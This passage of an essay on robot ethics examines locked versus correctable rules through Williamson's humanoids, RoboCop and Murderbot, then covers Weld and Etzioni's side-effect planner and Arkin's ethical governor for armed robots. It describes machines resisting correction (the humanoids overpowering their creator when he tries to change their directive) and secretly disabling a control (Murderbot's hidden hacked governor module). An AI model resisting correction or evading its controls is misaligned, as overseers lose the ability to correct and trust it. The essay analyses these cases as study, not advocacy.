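Sledge changed his mind after a stranger broke in and tried to shoot him. To find out why the man hated him, he toured the planet and found people sitting idle because the humanoids had left them nothing to do. He decided that the directive must allow people to work, take risks and live with the consequences. He thought he could change it because he had given himself an exemption. Without his permission, humanoids were not to touch him, enter a place where he was or interfere with his freedom. But when he tried to alter the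 circuits, they overpowered him and put him on a ship, because the exemption ranked below the directive and he was now as dangerous to it as anybody else.

His later attempts fail too. With Underhill's help, he builds a device to destroy Wing IV from a distance by setting off nuclear fusion in its seas. The humanoids know about it all along and let him finish, because they will eventually need the new power source. They have already shielded the Central, using what they learned from the stranger's equipment, so an earlier attack has made them harder to stop.

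Once the danger to the directive is over, the exemption applies again. Sledge collapses, and the humanoid beside him does nothing because he has not asked for help. He gives up the exemption, and the humanoids save his life but remove his memory of inventing them. They tell Underhill that Sledge had a brain tumour that caused delusions. Underhill, afraid that they will operate on him next, says he is perfectly happy.

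In *The Humanoids*, rebels with psychic powers try to reach Wing IV and change the directive there, but they also fail. The novel's main character, a scientist named Clay Forester, accepts the humanoids only after his mind comes under outside control. Williamson leaves it unclear whether this is a happy ending.

### Locked rules and correctable rules

Sledge meets the fourth condition for a guarantee, a check that nobody can skip or alter, better than any real engineer could. He fails the first condition because his rule is wrong, and the same check prevents anyone from correcting it. The hospital robot had the opposite problem, because its rule was so easy to change that a technician could spoil it.

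A rough calculation shows what a designer has to weigh. Let p be the chance that a rule is seriously wrong, c the chance that authorised people would correct a wrong rule in time, and q the chance that somebody would corrupt a rule that can be changed. Suppose that a wrong rule and a corrupted one do equal damage. With a locked rule, the chance of disaster is p. With a correctable rule it is roughly:

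q + p(1 − c)

Locking is therefore safer only when q is greater than pc. If p is 0.2 and c is 0.9, then pc is 0.18, and the designer should keep the rule correctable unless the chance of corruption is above 0.18. These numbers are invented, but they show that a lock is most useful when the designer is nearly certain of the rule or has little faith in the people who would correct it.

Two wars had given Sledge good evidence that people would misuse robots. He had no comparable evidence about the directive, because nobody had yet lived under it, and he took the absence of complaints as a sign that it was almost certainly not flawed. Corrupting a robot of the older kind would have affected only that robot, but every humanoid shares the same brain, so the mistake in the directive spread to every planet they reached.

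A designer can compromise by requiring several people to approve a change, or by making a rule lapse unless they renew it. The difficulty, as Sledge's exemption suggests, is that a machine with a duty to prevent harm has a reason to resist any change that it expects to lead to more harm, even if nobody has locked the rule. It might also try to influence the people who vote on renewal. Correction works only if the authority to change the rule ranks above the duty to protect, and Sledge's exemption ranked below it. But whoever holds that authority can turn the robots to other purposes, which is what Sledge feared the politicians would do.

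### RoboCop's hidden directive

In Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987), Omni Consumer Products, the company that runs the Detroit police, rebuilds a murdered officer, Alex Murphy, as a cyborg. He has three known directives, which are to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law, and a fourth that is classified. Murphy learns what the fourth is when he tries to arrest Dick Jones, a senior executive who has been working with the gang leader behind Murphy's death. His body starts to shut down, and Jones explains that this happens whenever Murphy tries to arrest a senior officer of the company.

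The fourth directive is better engineered than the other three. "The public trust" can be interpreted in many ways, but a machine can look up whether someone is a senior officer. The rule is clear and enforceable, but it protects the wrong people. The first of the four conditions, that the rules be right, must therefore mean right for everyone the robot affects, including people who had no part in choosing the rules. This applies outside the film too, because the company that builds a robot usually also writes its constraints. Mazur-Lejman (2017), in *Etyka robotow w bajkach*, an article on robot ethics in fables, writes that today's robot is not so much "more innocent" than a human being as more controllable. Being controllable makes it safer only if the people in control want it to be safe.

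Secrecy also makes the problem hard to find. A safety committee that read the three known directives would find little to object to, and RoboCop's ordinary police work would not reveal the fourth. Auditors of a robot's rules have to confirm both that the rules are good and that the list is complete.

At the end of *RoboCop*, the directive stops Murphy from shooting Jones, a company executive who has taken the chairman hostage. The chairman fires Jones, and Murphy is immediately free to shoot. The firing lifts the restriction without altering the directive, which protected Jones only while the company employed him.

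### Murderbot's governor module

In Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017), the first of her Murderbot stories, the narrator is a security unit, part machine and part human tissue, that a company rents out to protect a group of scientists. The company controls each unit with a governor module, which punishes disobedience with pain and can kill the unit. The narrator, which privately calls itself Murderbot, has disabled its module. It keeps this secret and spends as much time as it can watching serials.

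Murderbot still protects its clients, although nothing now forces it to. Early in the book, it rescues one scientist from a huge creature and calmly talks another, who is in shock, to safety. A client watching the rescue could not tell whether Murderbot was obeying its module or acting by choice. Wells goes further than Asimov did in "Evidence" by removing the constraint but keeping the good conduct, so the module cannot explain Murderbot's behavior.

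The governor module may even have made Murderbot more dangerous. Murderbot once killed 57 people, and it blames a malfunction of the module it had then. It says it hacked the replacement so that this could not happen again. In a later story, it finds evidence that malicious software was involved. Intruders can also exploit this kind of control. In *All Systems Red*, attackers use override devices to take over other security units, and when they fit one to Murderbot, it shoots itself to avoid killing its clients.

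The scientists eventually discover that the module is disabled. One of them distrusts the unit because of the earlier deaths, but their leader, Dr Mensah, trusts it because of how it has treated them. She judges it by its record, as Moor would. Readers have better evidence than she does because they know its thoughts. A unit that had disabled its module and was waiting for a chance to do harm could have the same record. Wells's story shows that a robot can behave well without a restraint, but buyers still have a reason to want one because they cannot read a robot's mind.

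### Lem's objection to Asimov's laws

In his essay "Robots in Science Fiction" (1970), Stanislaw Lem, the Polish author of *Solaris*, doubted that restraints of this kind could ever be reliable in a thinking machine. He complained that Asimov had only reversed the old legends about artificial beings, replacing a villain with a hero whom engineers had condemned to be good. The essay also appeared in *SF Commentary 19, Stanislaw Lem*, an issue of an Australian fan magazine edited by Gillespie.

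Lem's objection is logical and does not depend on the state of technology. For him, being intelligent means being able to change one's existing programme deliberately, in pursuit of goals one has set oneself. If so, nobody can give an intelligent robot a law that it is certain to keep forever. Only a robot that was to some extent stupid could be guaranteed to stay harmless. Intelligent robots might be friendly for as long as they existed, but their builders could not be sure of it.

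Lem's argument requires an intelligent being to be able to change all of its programme, or at least the part that contains the laws. That is doubtful, as people cannot decide to stop feeling pain, and nobody thinks them stupid for it. Even a robot that could delete its wish for people to be safe would have a reason to keep it, because deleting it would usually make them less safe. The humanoids never try to drop their directive, although Lem might not count them as intelligent, since Sledge says they are not creative.

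Lem's conclusion is more convincing for broad laws, because a robot can escape them through interpretation, without rewriting anything. It has to interpret words such as "harm" and "human" using the same intelligence that the law is supposed to restrain. Asimov's robots arrive at the Zeroth Law in this way. A limit outside the robot's reasoning is harder to escape like this. If a delivery robot's motor is too weak to break a bone, the robot cannot overcome that limit by reasoning, however intelligent it is, though it might find another way to hurt someone.

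Zebrowski (2021) argues in *Artificial instinct* that Lem's fictional robots have human flaws, and that researchers who try to build human-like minds should expect the same flaws. One of Lem's machines insists that two and two make seven, then tears itself from its foundations to hunt the inventor who corrected it. This adds a practical reason to doubt the laws, since a machine that copies human thinking may also resent being corrected, as people do.

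### What fiction can establish

A story can show how a rule might fail, provided the failure comes from the rule and not from technology the author has invented. One way to check is to imagine the story without the invention. Without a brain that can control machines on many planets at once, the humanoids could not take over human civilisation, so the story is weak evidence that a protective rule would lead to conquest. But a single care robot with the same directive could still refuse to open the door for Sorell's old man, who wants to go for a steep walk. This overprotection comes from the rule, so engineers should take it seriously.

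A real robot could easily have RoboCop's fourth directive, because any programmer could write a hidden exception for company executives. Murderbot's kindness is harder to reproduce. Murderbot is kind without its restraints because Wells gave it a conscience, and a manufacturer that removed a real robot's restraints could not count on the robot having one.

Fiction cannot show how often a failure would happen, because that requires knowing how many robots had followed a rule, for how long, and how many had gone wrong. Google DeepMind's researchers have drawn a benchmark from 824 works, mostly science fiction. A collection that large can suggest many more kinds of failure than one author would, but it still doesn't supply those figures, because the share of its robots that misbehave depends on what makes a good plot.

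The choice of stories also affects which failures people look for. Zebrowski counts 13 mentions of Asimov's laws across nine chapters of *Robot Ethics*, a 2012 collection of academic essays, and argues that starting from them has narrowed the field. Someone who knows only Asimov will look for conflicts between laws and may not think to check for a hidden fourth directive. Reading more widely would help with that, but engineers still have to build or simulate a care robot to measure how often it keeps a door shut when it should open it.

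## Weld and Etzioni's First Law for planning programs

Weld and Etzioni (1994), at the University of Washington, made an early attempt to get Asimov's First Law to work in a real program. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they asked how an agent could obey orders without doing harm along the way. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" because they expected society to reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

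In two of Weld and Etzioni's examples, an agent follows its orders but causes harm not mentioned in them. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, told to reduce disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

Weld and Etzioni worked mainly with softbots that ran on Unix and used ordinary commands to copy files, send mail and look people up. The method also applies to robots because it deals only with descriptions of actions, and "drive to the ward" can be described in the same way as "delete this file". Weld and Etzioni admitted that "The First Law of Agenthood" would have been a better title, but kept the word "robotics" as a tribute to Asimov.

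Reliable perception is harder to achieve in a robot than in software. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) recommended studying intelligence in software, partly because it avoids difficulties that physical machines cannot. A softbot can list the files in a directory and be nearly certain of the result, while the hospital robot's sensor can miss a patient behind a linen cart.

### How a planner works

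A planning program, or planner, starts from a description of the current facts, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current facts to the goal.

Suppose the disk is 93% full and holds a large document called paper.tex, which has no backup on tape. The softbot has two actions:

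- delete(f) requires that file f exists. Afterwards f no longer exists, and its disk space is free.
- archive(f) requires that file f exists. Afterwards there is a copy of f on tape.

Many planners work backwards from the goal. They pick an action that would achieve it, then treat any unmet preconditions of that action as new goals. If a choice fails, they go back and try another. Here the search is short because deleting paper.tex brings disk use below 90% in one step.

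That plan is correct by the usual standard because it reaches the goal. Etzioni and Weld (1994) point out in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* that this standard is too weak for safety, since many plans may reach the same goal with different side effects.

### Two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni's stronger constraint is called dont-disturb. It names a condition that the agent must never make false. Let W0 be the state of the world when the agent gets its order, and Wj the state after step j of a plan with n steps. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every instance of the condition C:

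if C is true in W0, then C is true in Wj, for every j from 1 to n

To protect documents, a user could give the softbot this constraint, which covers every file f:

dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f exists)

The softbot may then delete a file that has a tape copy, but not one that exists only on the disk.

The definition measures harm relative to the state in which the agent found the world. If a constraint protects the privacy of someone's files and one of them is already public, the agent need not hide it but may not expose any others. As a result, these constraints can never contradict one another. A robot ordered not to disturb "the door is open" or "the door is shut" can comply by leaving the door as it is. With dont-disturb constraints alone, doing nothing is always permitted, so the agent, unlike the hospital robot, never runs out of permitted actions, although waiting may still be harmful.

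The weaker constraint, restore, covers conditions that the agent may disturb as long as it restores them by the end of its plan. For example, a softbot may uncompress a file to search it but should compress it again afterwards. Similarly, a robot would close the drawers it had opened.

Of the two constraints, only dont-disturb is a side constraint in Nozick's sense. It overrides the user's goal, so the agent should refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking the constraint. The user's goal overrides a restore constraint, because Weld and Etzioni assumed that a user would rather have the job done untidily than not at all.

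### Repairing an unsafe step

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the two would conflict. If an effect makes P false and the constraint protects "P or Q", they conflict only when Q is also false. Deleting paper.tex makes "paper.tex exists" false, so it breaks the constraint on documents only if paper.tex is not on tape.

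The planner then has four possible repairs:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage. A step that leaves a door unlocked is harmless if the door was unlocked before.
- Confront: the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, so the planner adds the goal of preventing them. If moving a tray spills water only when the jug on it has no lid, the robot puts the lid on first.
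- Evade: the constraint can stay true in another way, so the planner adds the goal of making that other way true.
- Refuse: the planner rejects the action and searches for a different one.

In the disk example, disavowal fails because paper.tex exists at the start. Confrontation fails because deletion always removes a file. Evasion works. The planner adds the goal "paper.tex is on tape", finds that archive(paper.tex) achieves it, and plans to archive the document before deleting it. The constraint also protects the copy, because any step that erased the tape after the original was deleted would fail the same test.

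If the tape drive were broken, the planner would have to reject the deletion and look for another option, perhaps a file with an older tape copy. The softbot would refuse the user's request only if every option failed.

Weld and Etzioni chose such simple constraints to keep the computation manageable. They considered giving the agent a numerical measure of how good each state of the world is, but it might have to examine every plan to find the best one. They also considered making it prove that each action was harmless, which would take too long. Their own test is quick, since its time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Rejecting unsafe actions can shorten the overall search by leaving fewer options, but it can also force the planner to look much further for a safe plan, or to search forever.

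The planner handles restore constraints in a second phase. Once it has a safe plan, it adds a cleanup goal for each condition the plan disturbs, and abandons any it cannot achieve. It must also check the cleanup, because wiping a counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. Because cleanup is considered only in the second phase, the first may choose an action that makes a permanent mess even when another action would reach the goal without one. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they studied, and they thought this was because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

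### Constraints in the search and constraints at the end

An ethical filter that checks a finished proposal would also have saved paper.tex by blocking its deletion, but the disk would have stayed 93% full. The planner applies the constraint while it can still change the plan, so it saves the document and also frees the space.

The same approach would help the hospital robot when the corridor is closed. Suppose its planner has a description of the ward route in which the robot comes within a metre of a patient only if someone is in the aisle, and an action for asking a nurse to clear the aisle. The confront repair would then have the robot ask first and drive through afterwards, much as a human porter would, with no exception to the one-metre rule. But the planner can find this solution only if a designer has given it that action, and it would assume that the nurse agrees.

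Later planners make more use of constraints during the search. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) examines conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. The simplest method is to discard any state in which the condition is true. The planners in the study also learn to recognise states from which a violation has become unavoidable, so they can abandon those paths sooner. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than the simplest method.

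A constraint inside the planner applies only to plans that the planner makes. If a technician steers the hospital robot by remote control, the commands bypass the planner and its constraints. A separate filter just before the wheels would check those commands too, so a cautious designer would want both.

### What the method leaves open

Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to formalise the First Law, and they ended with a long list of open questions. In July 1994, they described their ideas for a safety mechanism as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented". The case for the method therefore rests on its logic and a few worked examples, with no record of how a constrained softbot behaved.

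The logic assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the effects in its description. These are strong assumptions, and Weld and Etzioni considered how to relax the first two their most important open question. Their own softbot already worked without complete information. When a user asked it to send memos to "Mitchell" at Carnegie Mellon University, it could not assume that the one Mitchell it had on record was the only one there, so it looked up the others and, if necessary, asked the user to choose. A safe softbot would need similar care before deleting anything. If its records wrongly showed a tape copy of paper.tex, it would delete the document without being able to detect that it had broken a rule. Even if its records were correct, the user might edit the document between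 the archiving and the deletion, and lose the changes. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) describe incomplete models as inevitable outside controlled settings.

Weld and Etzioni also asked whether constraints of this kind are the right way to represent harm. Some harm consists of using too much of something. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a ban on breaking them is useless, and what matters is how many are broken. They suggested that agents should be thrifty with valuable resources, but finding the thriftiest plan might again mean examining every plan.

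Preventing harm through inaction, the second half of the First Law, was harder still, and Weld and Etzioni left it out of their method. They considered "vigilant" agents, which would stop people from harming themselves, but thought users would find them extremely annoying. Such an agent might tidy up while someone was still working, or neglect useful jobs to keep watching for dangers it could prevent.

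Weld and Etzioni said much less about who writes the constraints. They observed that users may have different notions of harm, which is a reason to keep the constraints separate from the rest of the program. But they took the list of constraints as given. Their document example shows how hard it is to write even one constraint correctly. The condition "f is on tape" does not specify which version is on tape, so the softbot could delete this week's draft because last year's is in the archive. Of the four conditions, the planner does most to meet the safe fallback, since it looks for acceptable alternatives before it gives up. It relies on other people to supply the right rules and assumes that its facts are correct.

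### Later research on side effects

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, responded directly to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. They dropped the assumption that an action's effects are certain by using Markov decision processes, mathematical models that give each possible outcome of an action a probability. They added four types of safety constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour, proved that their algorithm enforces them, and reported results from a real deployment.

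Other researchers have tried to do without a list of protected conditions. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change not specified in the goal, and have the planner make as few as possible. Since many changes are harmless, they also tried counting only those that stop others from reaching their own goals. In one test, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, which animals then cannot enter. The direct route to its factory cuts off a beaver and a raccoon from all three places they might want to reach. A planner that takes the animals' goals into account has the truck clean up some of the oil, so that only one place remains cut off.

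The better plan took 38 seconds to find, while the direct one took half a second. Across the experiments, every method of avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. Someone also still has to write a list, though it now covers what others may want to do. The planner must also be able to represent the damage. If its description of a room has no term for a broken vase, it cannot count breaking one as a change.

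Most of this research concerns agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, and a common method is to subtract a penalty for side effects. In Nozick's terms, that makes avoiding harm a goal, not a constraint. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured the effect of such a penalty on agents built on language models, which did favours for one another that could harm an absent team. The penalty reduced the rate of harm in the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also did fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less. The researchers also tried automatic reports of the errors that earlier actions had caused downstream. Their results suggest that such reports can help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do them, which is closer to Weld and Etzioni's "evade" than to their "refuse".

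The usual tests of agents count completed tasks, which creates an incentive to go ahead when an agent should stop. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls this incentive "compliance bias" and gives a deleted database record as an example of an irreversible action. Researchers have also begun to study how agents can repair harm afterwards. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compare how well two agents repair damage on a computer, and one criterion is whether the repair causes new harm, such as downtime, which is the same concern as in the example of crumbs on the clean floor.

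Language-model agents do not usually have the explicit list of effects that a 1994 planner checked before each step. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating such agents. It also describes attempts to train better behaviour from examples of mistakes. In test tasks where a contact's name was ambiguous, none of the trained versions learned to ask which person the user meant. Etzioni and Weld's softbot could ask about Mitchell because its programmers had written that step in.

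## Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has proposed building the laws of war into armed robots. His ethical governor is a filter that checks only the robot's attacks. The US Army funded the research, which the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)* presents as work on "an artificial conscience". In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype and ran it in a simulator. The prototype stores each rule as a record in a database, which makes it the most literal proposal for storing ethics as data.

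Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, the device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin's governor receives a finished proposal from the robot's control software just before the command reaches the weapons, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner applied its constraints while making a plan. His team called the governor a "bolt-on" component. When the governor blocks an attack, it can request another plan from the planning software, and it warns the human operator that the attack might have broken a rule.

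### Rules as database records

The team's published example of a record forbids attacks close to cultural property:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A passage protecting religious buildings, museums, monuments and the like |
| Logical form | The robot has identified a target AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

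Another field gives each rule's category, such as military necessity, proportionality or discrimination (telling legitimate targets from everyone else). The governor uses this field only to put the rules in order.

An operator can read the two descriptions to learn why the governor blocked an attack, but they don't affect whether the robot fires, which depends on the type, the active flag and the logical form. This weakens the main appeal of ethics as data, which is that people who don't program can audit it. A military lawyer who approved the full description would have approved a passage about buildings and monuments, but the program tests whether a target is near something it classes as a landmark. The lawyer would also need to know what distance counts as "near" and who decided what counts as a landmark.

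The governor keeps its rules in two stores. The long-term store holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which apply on every mission. Changing one requires "two-key permission", so nobody can do it alone. The short-term store holds the rules of engagement, a commander's instructions about when, where and against whom troops may use force on a particular mission. These also include prohibitions, but they are the only rules that can require the robot to kill, for example by obliging it to attack enemy convoys.

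### The order of the checks

Each time the control software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into short statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It then applies its tests in a fixed order:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The robot is certain enough about what the target is. Commanders set the threshold before the mission.
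3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies.
5. The expected harm to civilians and their property is acceptable, given how important the target is.

Let F1 to Fm be the conditions in the active prohibitions, and O1 to On those in the active obligations. Once the robot has its authorisation and has identified the target, the rules permit an attack if:

NOT (F1 or F2 or … or Fm) AND (O1 or O2 or … or On)

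The attack must still pass the proportionality test. If it fails at any stage, the governor suppresses it, and in the prototype the aircraft carries on with its mission.

This order avoids the deadlock in the hospital robot, where one rule forbade entering the ward and another forbade waiting. In Arkin's design, an obligation never outweighs a prohibition and only permits an attack when nothing forbids it, so the robot can always hold fire. That fallback is sound for an aircraft hunting convoys, but less sound for a robot guarding a village from gunmen, who could kill the villagers while the robot holds fire.

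The formula can fail when information is missing. A prohibition on attacking near a hospital applies only if the governor has the statement "the target is near a hospital". If the hospital is missing from the map and the sensors do not recognise it, the governor treats the condition as false and does not apply the prohibition. A more cautious designer could allow the robot to attack only after establishing that no hospital was nearby, but it would then attack much less often. Errors of this kind can be deadly. In 2026 the Pentagon was investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The school stood beside a naval base, and a governor could have protected it only if the school was in its data.

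For the proportionality test, the governor searches the available weapons and the positions from which the aircraft could release them. It rejects any option that breaks a prohibition and looks for the one that would do the least harm. A table then sets how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of the prototype's five levels of military necessity: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The team described these values as purely hypothetical.

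In Nozick's terms, the governor mixes constraints with goals. The protection of hospitals is a side constraint, because no target is important enough to justify damaging one. Civilians outside protected buildings have only the proportionality test, which weighs their deaths against the value of the target. At level 5 the table blocks nothing, so only the search for the least harmful option protects them.

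### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team described two test scenarios in detail. In both, a simulated unmanned aircraft flies a set route with orders to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two marked zones. The team had the control software propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have proposals to check.

In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a permitted zone, and the aircraft has identified them with confidence. The control software proposes an attack. The governor's statements place the target near a cultural landmark, so the attack is prohibited. The governor blocks it and passes the reason to the planning software.

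Most people would agree with the decision, though perhaps not with the reason for it. The rule protects the cemetery rather than the mourners, so this prohibition would not have applied if the same soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field. The passage in the record also concerns buildings and monuments. A cemetery is not obviously either, but the team decided to count it as a landmark. An enemy who worked out the rule could exploit it by meeting in cemeteries.

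In the other scenario, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition rules out an attack in general, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor checks proportionality. It rejects one release position because the blast would damage the hospital. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for the military necessity, which the team had set at level 2. It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. No available position would have eliminated the risk to civilians, and the governor permits the attack.

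The team presented this as a success, and by the program's own standard it was. But the fate of the people in the taxi depended on a number somebody entered before takeoff. If it had been set to level 1, the governor would have held fire. A human pilot might well also consider waiting a few minutes to see whether the convoy moves away from the taxi, but the governor's search covers weapons and positions, not time.

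The two scenarios show that the design is feasible. Engineers can write rules of war as logical conditions, and a program can apply them to an attack and produce the answer its designers intended. But Arkin's team chose the cases and reported no failure rates, so the scenarios don't show how often a governor would go wrong. The team also called accurate identification of targets "a major assumption" of their research. A simulator can label a group of figures as enemy soldiers, but on a battlefield the robot has to identify them itself.

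### The comparison with human soldiers

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that an armed robot could behave better than human soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would be enough to save civilian lives. He reasons that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. It also has no anger or desire for revenge. Robots may eventually have better sensors than people, and they can combine information from many sources faster. They also need not share the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to existing beliefs. Arkin thinks this tendency helped lead the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

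For evidence of how soldiers behave, he relies mainly on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's Office. A mental health team had given anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines serving in Iraq, and it included questions about battlefield ethics. Among the results Arkin quotes are these:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
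| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of those surveyed admitted mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or get important information, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

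These figures are disturbing, and the link with anger supports Arkin's point about emotion, but they cover only soldiers. The survey recorded what soldiers thought and what they admitted doing, and the mistreatment in the 10% figure is far less serious than an unlawful killing. Arkin was comparing soldiers as they were in 2006 with robots he hoped engineers would build. No robot with a governor had been to war, so nobody had equivalent figures for robots.

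One survey result counts against the governor. Just under 10% of respondents said their unit modified the rules of engagement to get the mission done. In Arkin's design, these rules are in the short-term store, which changes with every mission and lacks the two-key protection. A unit that modifies its rules could do the same with a robot by editing a record, and the robot would then follow the new rule. The laws of war would still be in the long-term store, but the limits a commander had added would be gone.

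Arkin also suggests that robots could watch for abuses and report them, and that soldiers might behave better with a robot present. Since many of the troops would not report a comrade, an independent witness could do real good. But an unarmed robot with a camera would give the same benefit without the risk of arming it.

Arkin also cites S. L. A. Marshall's interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at his figures. If the figures are roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill. Arkin discusses this reluctance as a military weakness, but it also protects people whom a soldier has been wrongly told to shoot. A robot would have no such reluctance, so only its rules and its threshold of certainty would keep it from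 firing.

### Matthias on law and morality

In 2011 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the concept of an ethical governor is unsound, even if the sensors work and the rules are well written. In his view, a machine that enforces the laws of war and the rules of engagement is enforcing law and military orders, and neither is the same as ethics.

In the convoy scenario, the obligation to attack enemy convoys comes from the mission's orders. Attacking may be good tactics, but it is not a moral duty, and a pilot who spared the convoy for the sake of the people in the taxi would not obviously have done wrong. The laws of war also apply equally to both sides, whatever they are fighting for. An army that had invaded a peaceful neighbour could fit governors to its robots, obey every rule in the long-term store, and still be killing people it had no right to attack. A human soldier can refuse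 to take part in such a war, but the governor has no rule that would lead a robot to refuse.

Arkin has a reasonable answer, because his aim is narrower than the name "ethical governor" suggests. He wants to enforce international humanitarian law, and he calls the reasoning he hopes to build "bounded morality". Soldiers commit many plainly illegal acts, and a machine that prevented those would be worth having even if it could make no other moral judgments. This is another form of the minimum-standard reply to moral particularism.

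That answer defends the device but not calling it "ethical". The word could cause harm if commanders took the governor's permission to mean that the attack was morally right. In the convoy scenario, permission means only that the proposed attack broke none of the stored rules and that the expected deaths were within the limit in a table.

The My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers, suggests both how Arkin's governor could prevent atrocities and how it could fail. The killings were illegal, and revenge and fear played a large part in them. A robot with a rule against attacking civilians would have held fire, provided it recognised the villagers as civilians. But officers had told the troops beforehand that anyone still in the village would be an enemy or a sympathiser. If someone had entered that briefing into the robot's mission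 data, the governor might have treated every villager as a lawful target.

### Sharkey on recognising civilians

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, argues that robots lack sensors and vision software good enough to tell fighters from civilians. He also says that nobody has a definition of "civilian" that an engineer could program. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians as people who are not combatants and leaves the rest to common sense. He thinks that even with better sensors, a robot would lack the understanding of a situation that people use to tell a threat from a frightened bystander.

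Arkin's threshold of certainty is meant to address this difficulty, but it works only if the robot's estimate of its own certainty is accurate. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters, and that a robot classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 95% of the time. It will label 19 of the fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians as fighters, so 72% of the people it labels as fighters will be civilians. If it reported 95% certainty about each of these people, it would pass a threshold of 90% and be wrong most of the time. The numbers are invented, but where fighters are rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags civilians.

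Sharkey also divides proportionality into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm, and a hard one, deciding whether the military gain justifies any civilian deaths at all. The governor's search is an attempt at the easy problem. The hard one is left to whoever fills in the table and assigns each target its level of necessity. That person has to judge the value of a convoy, for example, before anyone knows what it is carrying or who is near it.

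Arkin lists software that can separate combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining", and he calls his own work very preliminary. He argues that soldiers find this distinction hard too, and that a robot can be more cautious. It can use a high threshold for identifying targets, and when it is unsure it can move closer to look, taking a risk that no commander should ask a soldier to take. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they could behave better than humans, but he opposed a permanent ban because the weapons might save lives.

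Image recognition has improved greatly since 2009, which weakens part of Sharkey's case, but his point about definitions has held up better. Under the laws of war, a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so, and a soldier who surrenders gains it. Both changes depend on what people are doing and why. A camera can show that a man is carrying a rifle, but the image may not show whether he is a fighter, a shepherd guarding his flock or a policeman.

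Arkin's moratorium would be a fair way to decide whether to allow armed robots if someone could run the test it requires. Researchers would need to know how often soldiers and robots wrongly attack civilians in similar situations, and the survey of troops in Iraq does not give that rate even for soldiers. An army that wanted the robots would also have a motive to declare that they had passed.

### The responsibility advisor and the override

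Arkin's wider design also includes a responsibility advisor. Before a mission, it shows the operator what the robot may and must do, and prompts the operator to accept responsibility for the robot's use of lethal force. The governor will not permit an attack until someone has done so. If the robot kills the wrong people, investigators can find out who authorised the mission and which rules were active, which is often hard to establish after soldiers have killed civilians.

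The operator can also overrule the governor, either by stopping an attack it has permitted or by ordering the robot to fire when it has blocked one. Each rule's record has an active flag, which can mark the rule as overridden by an operator.

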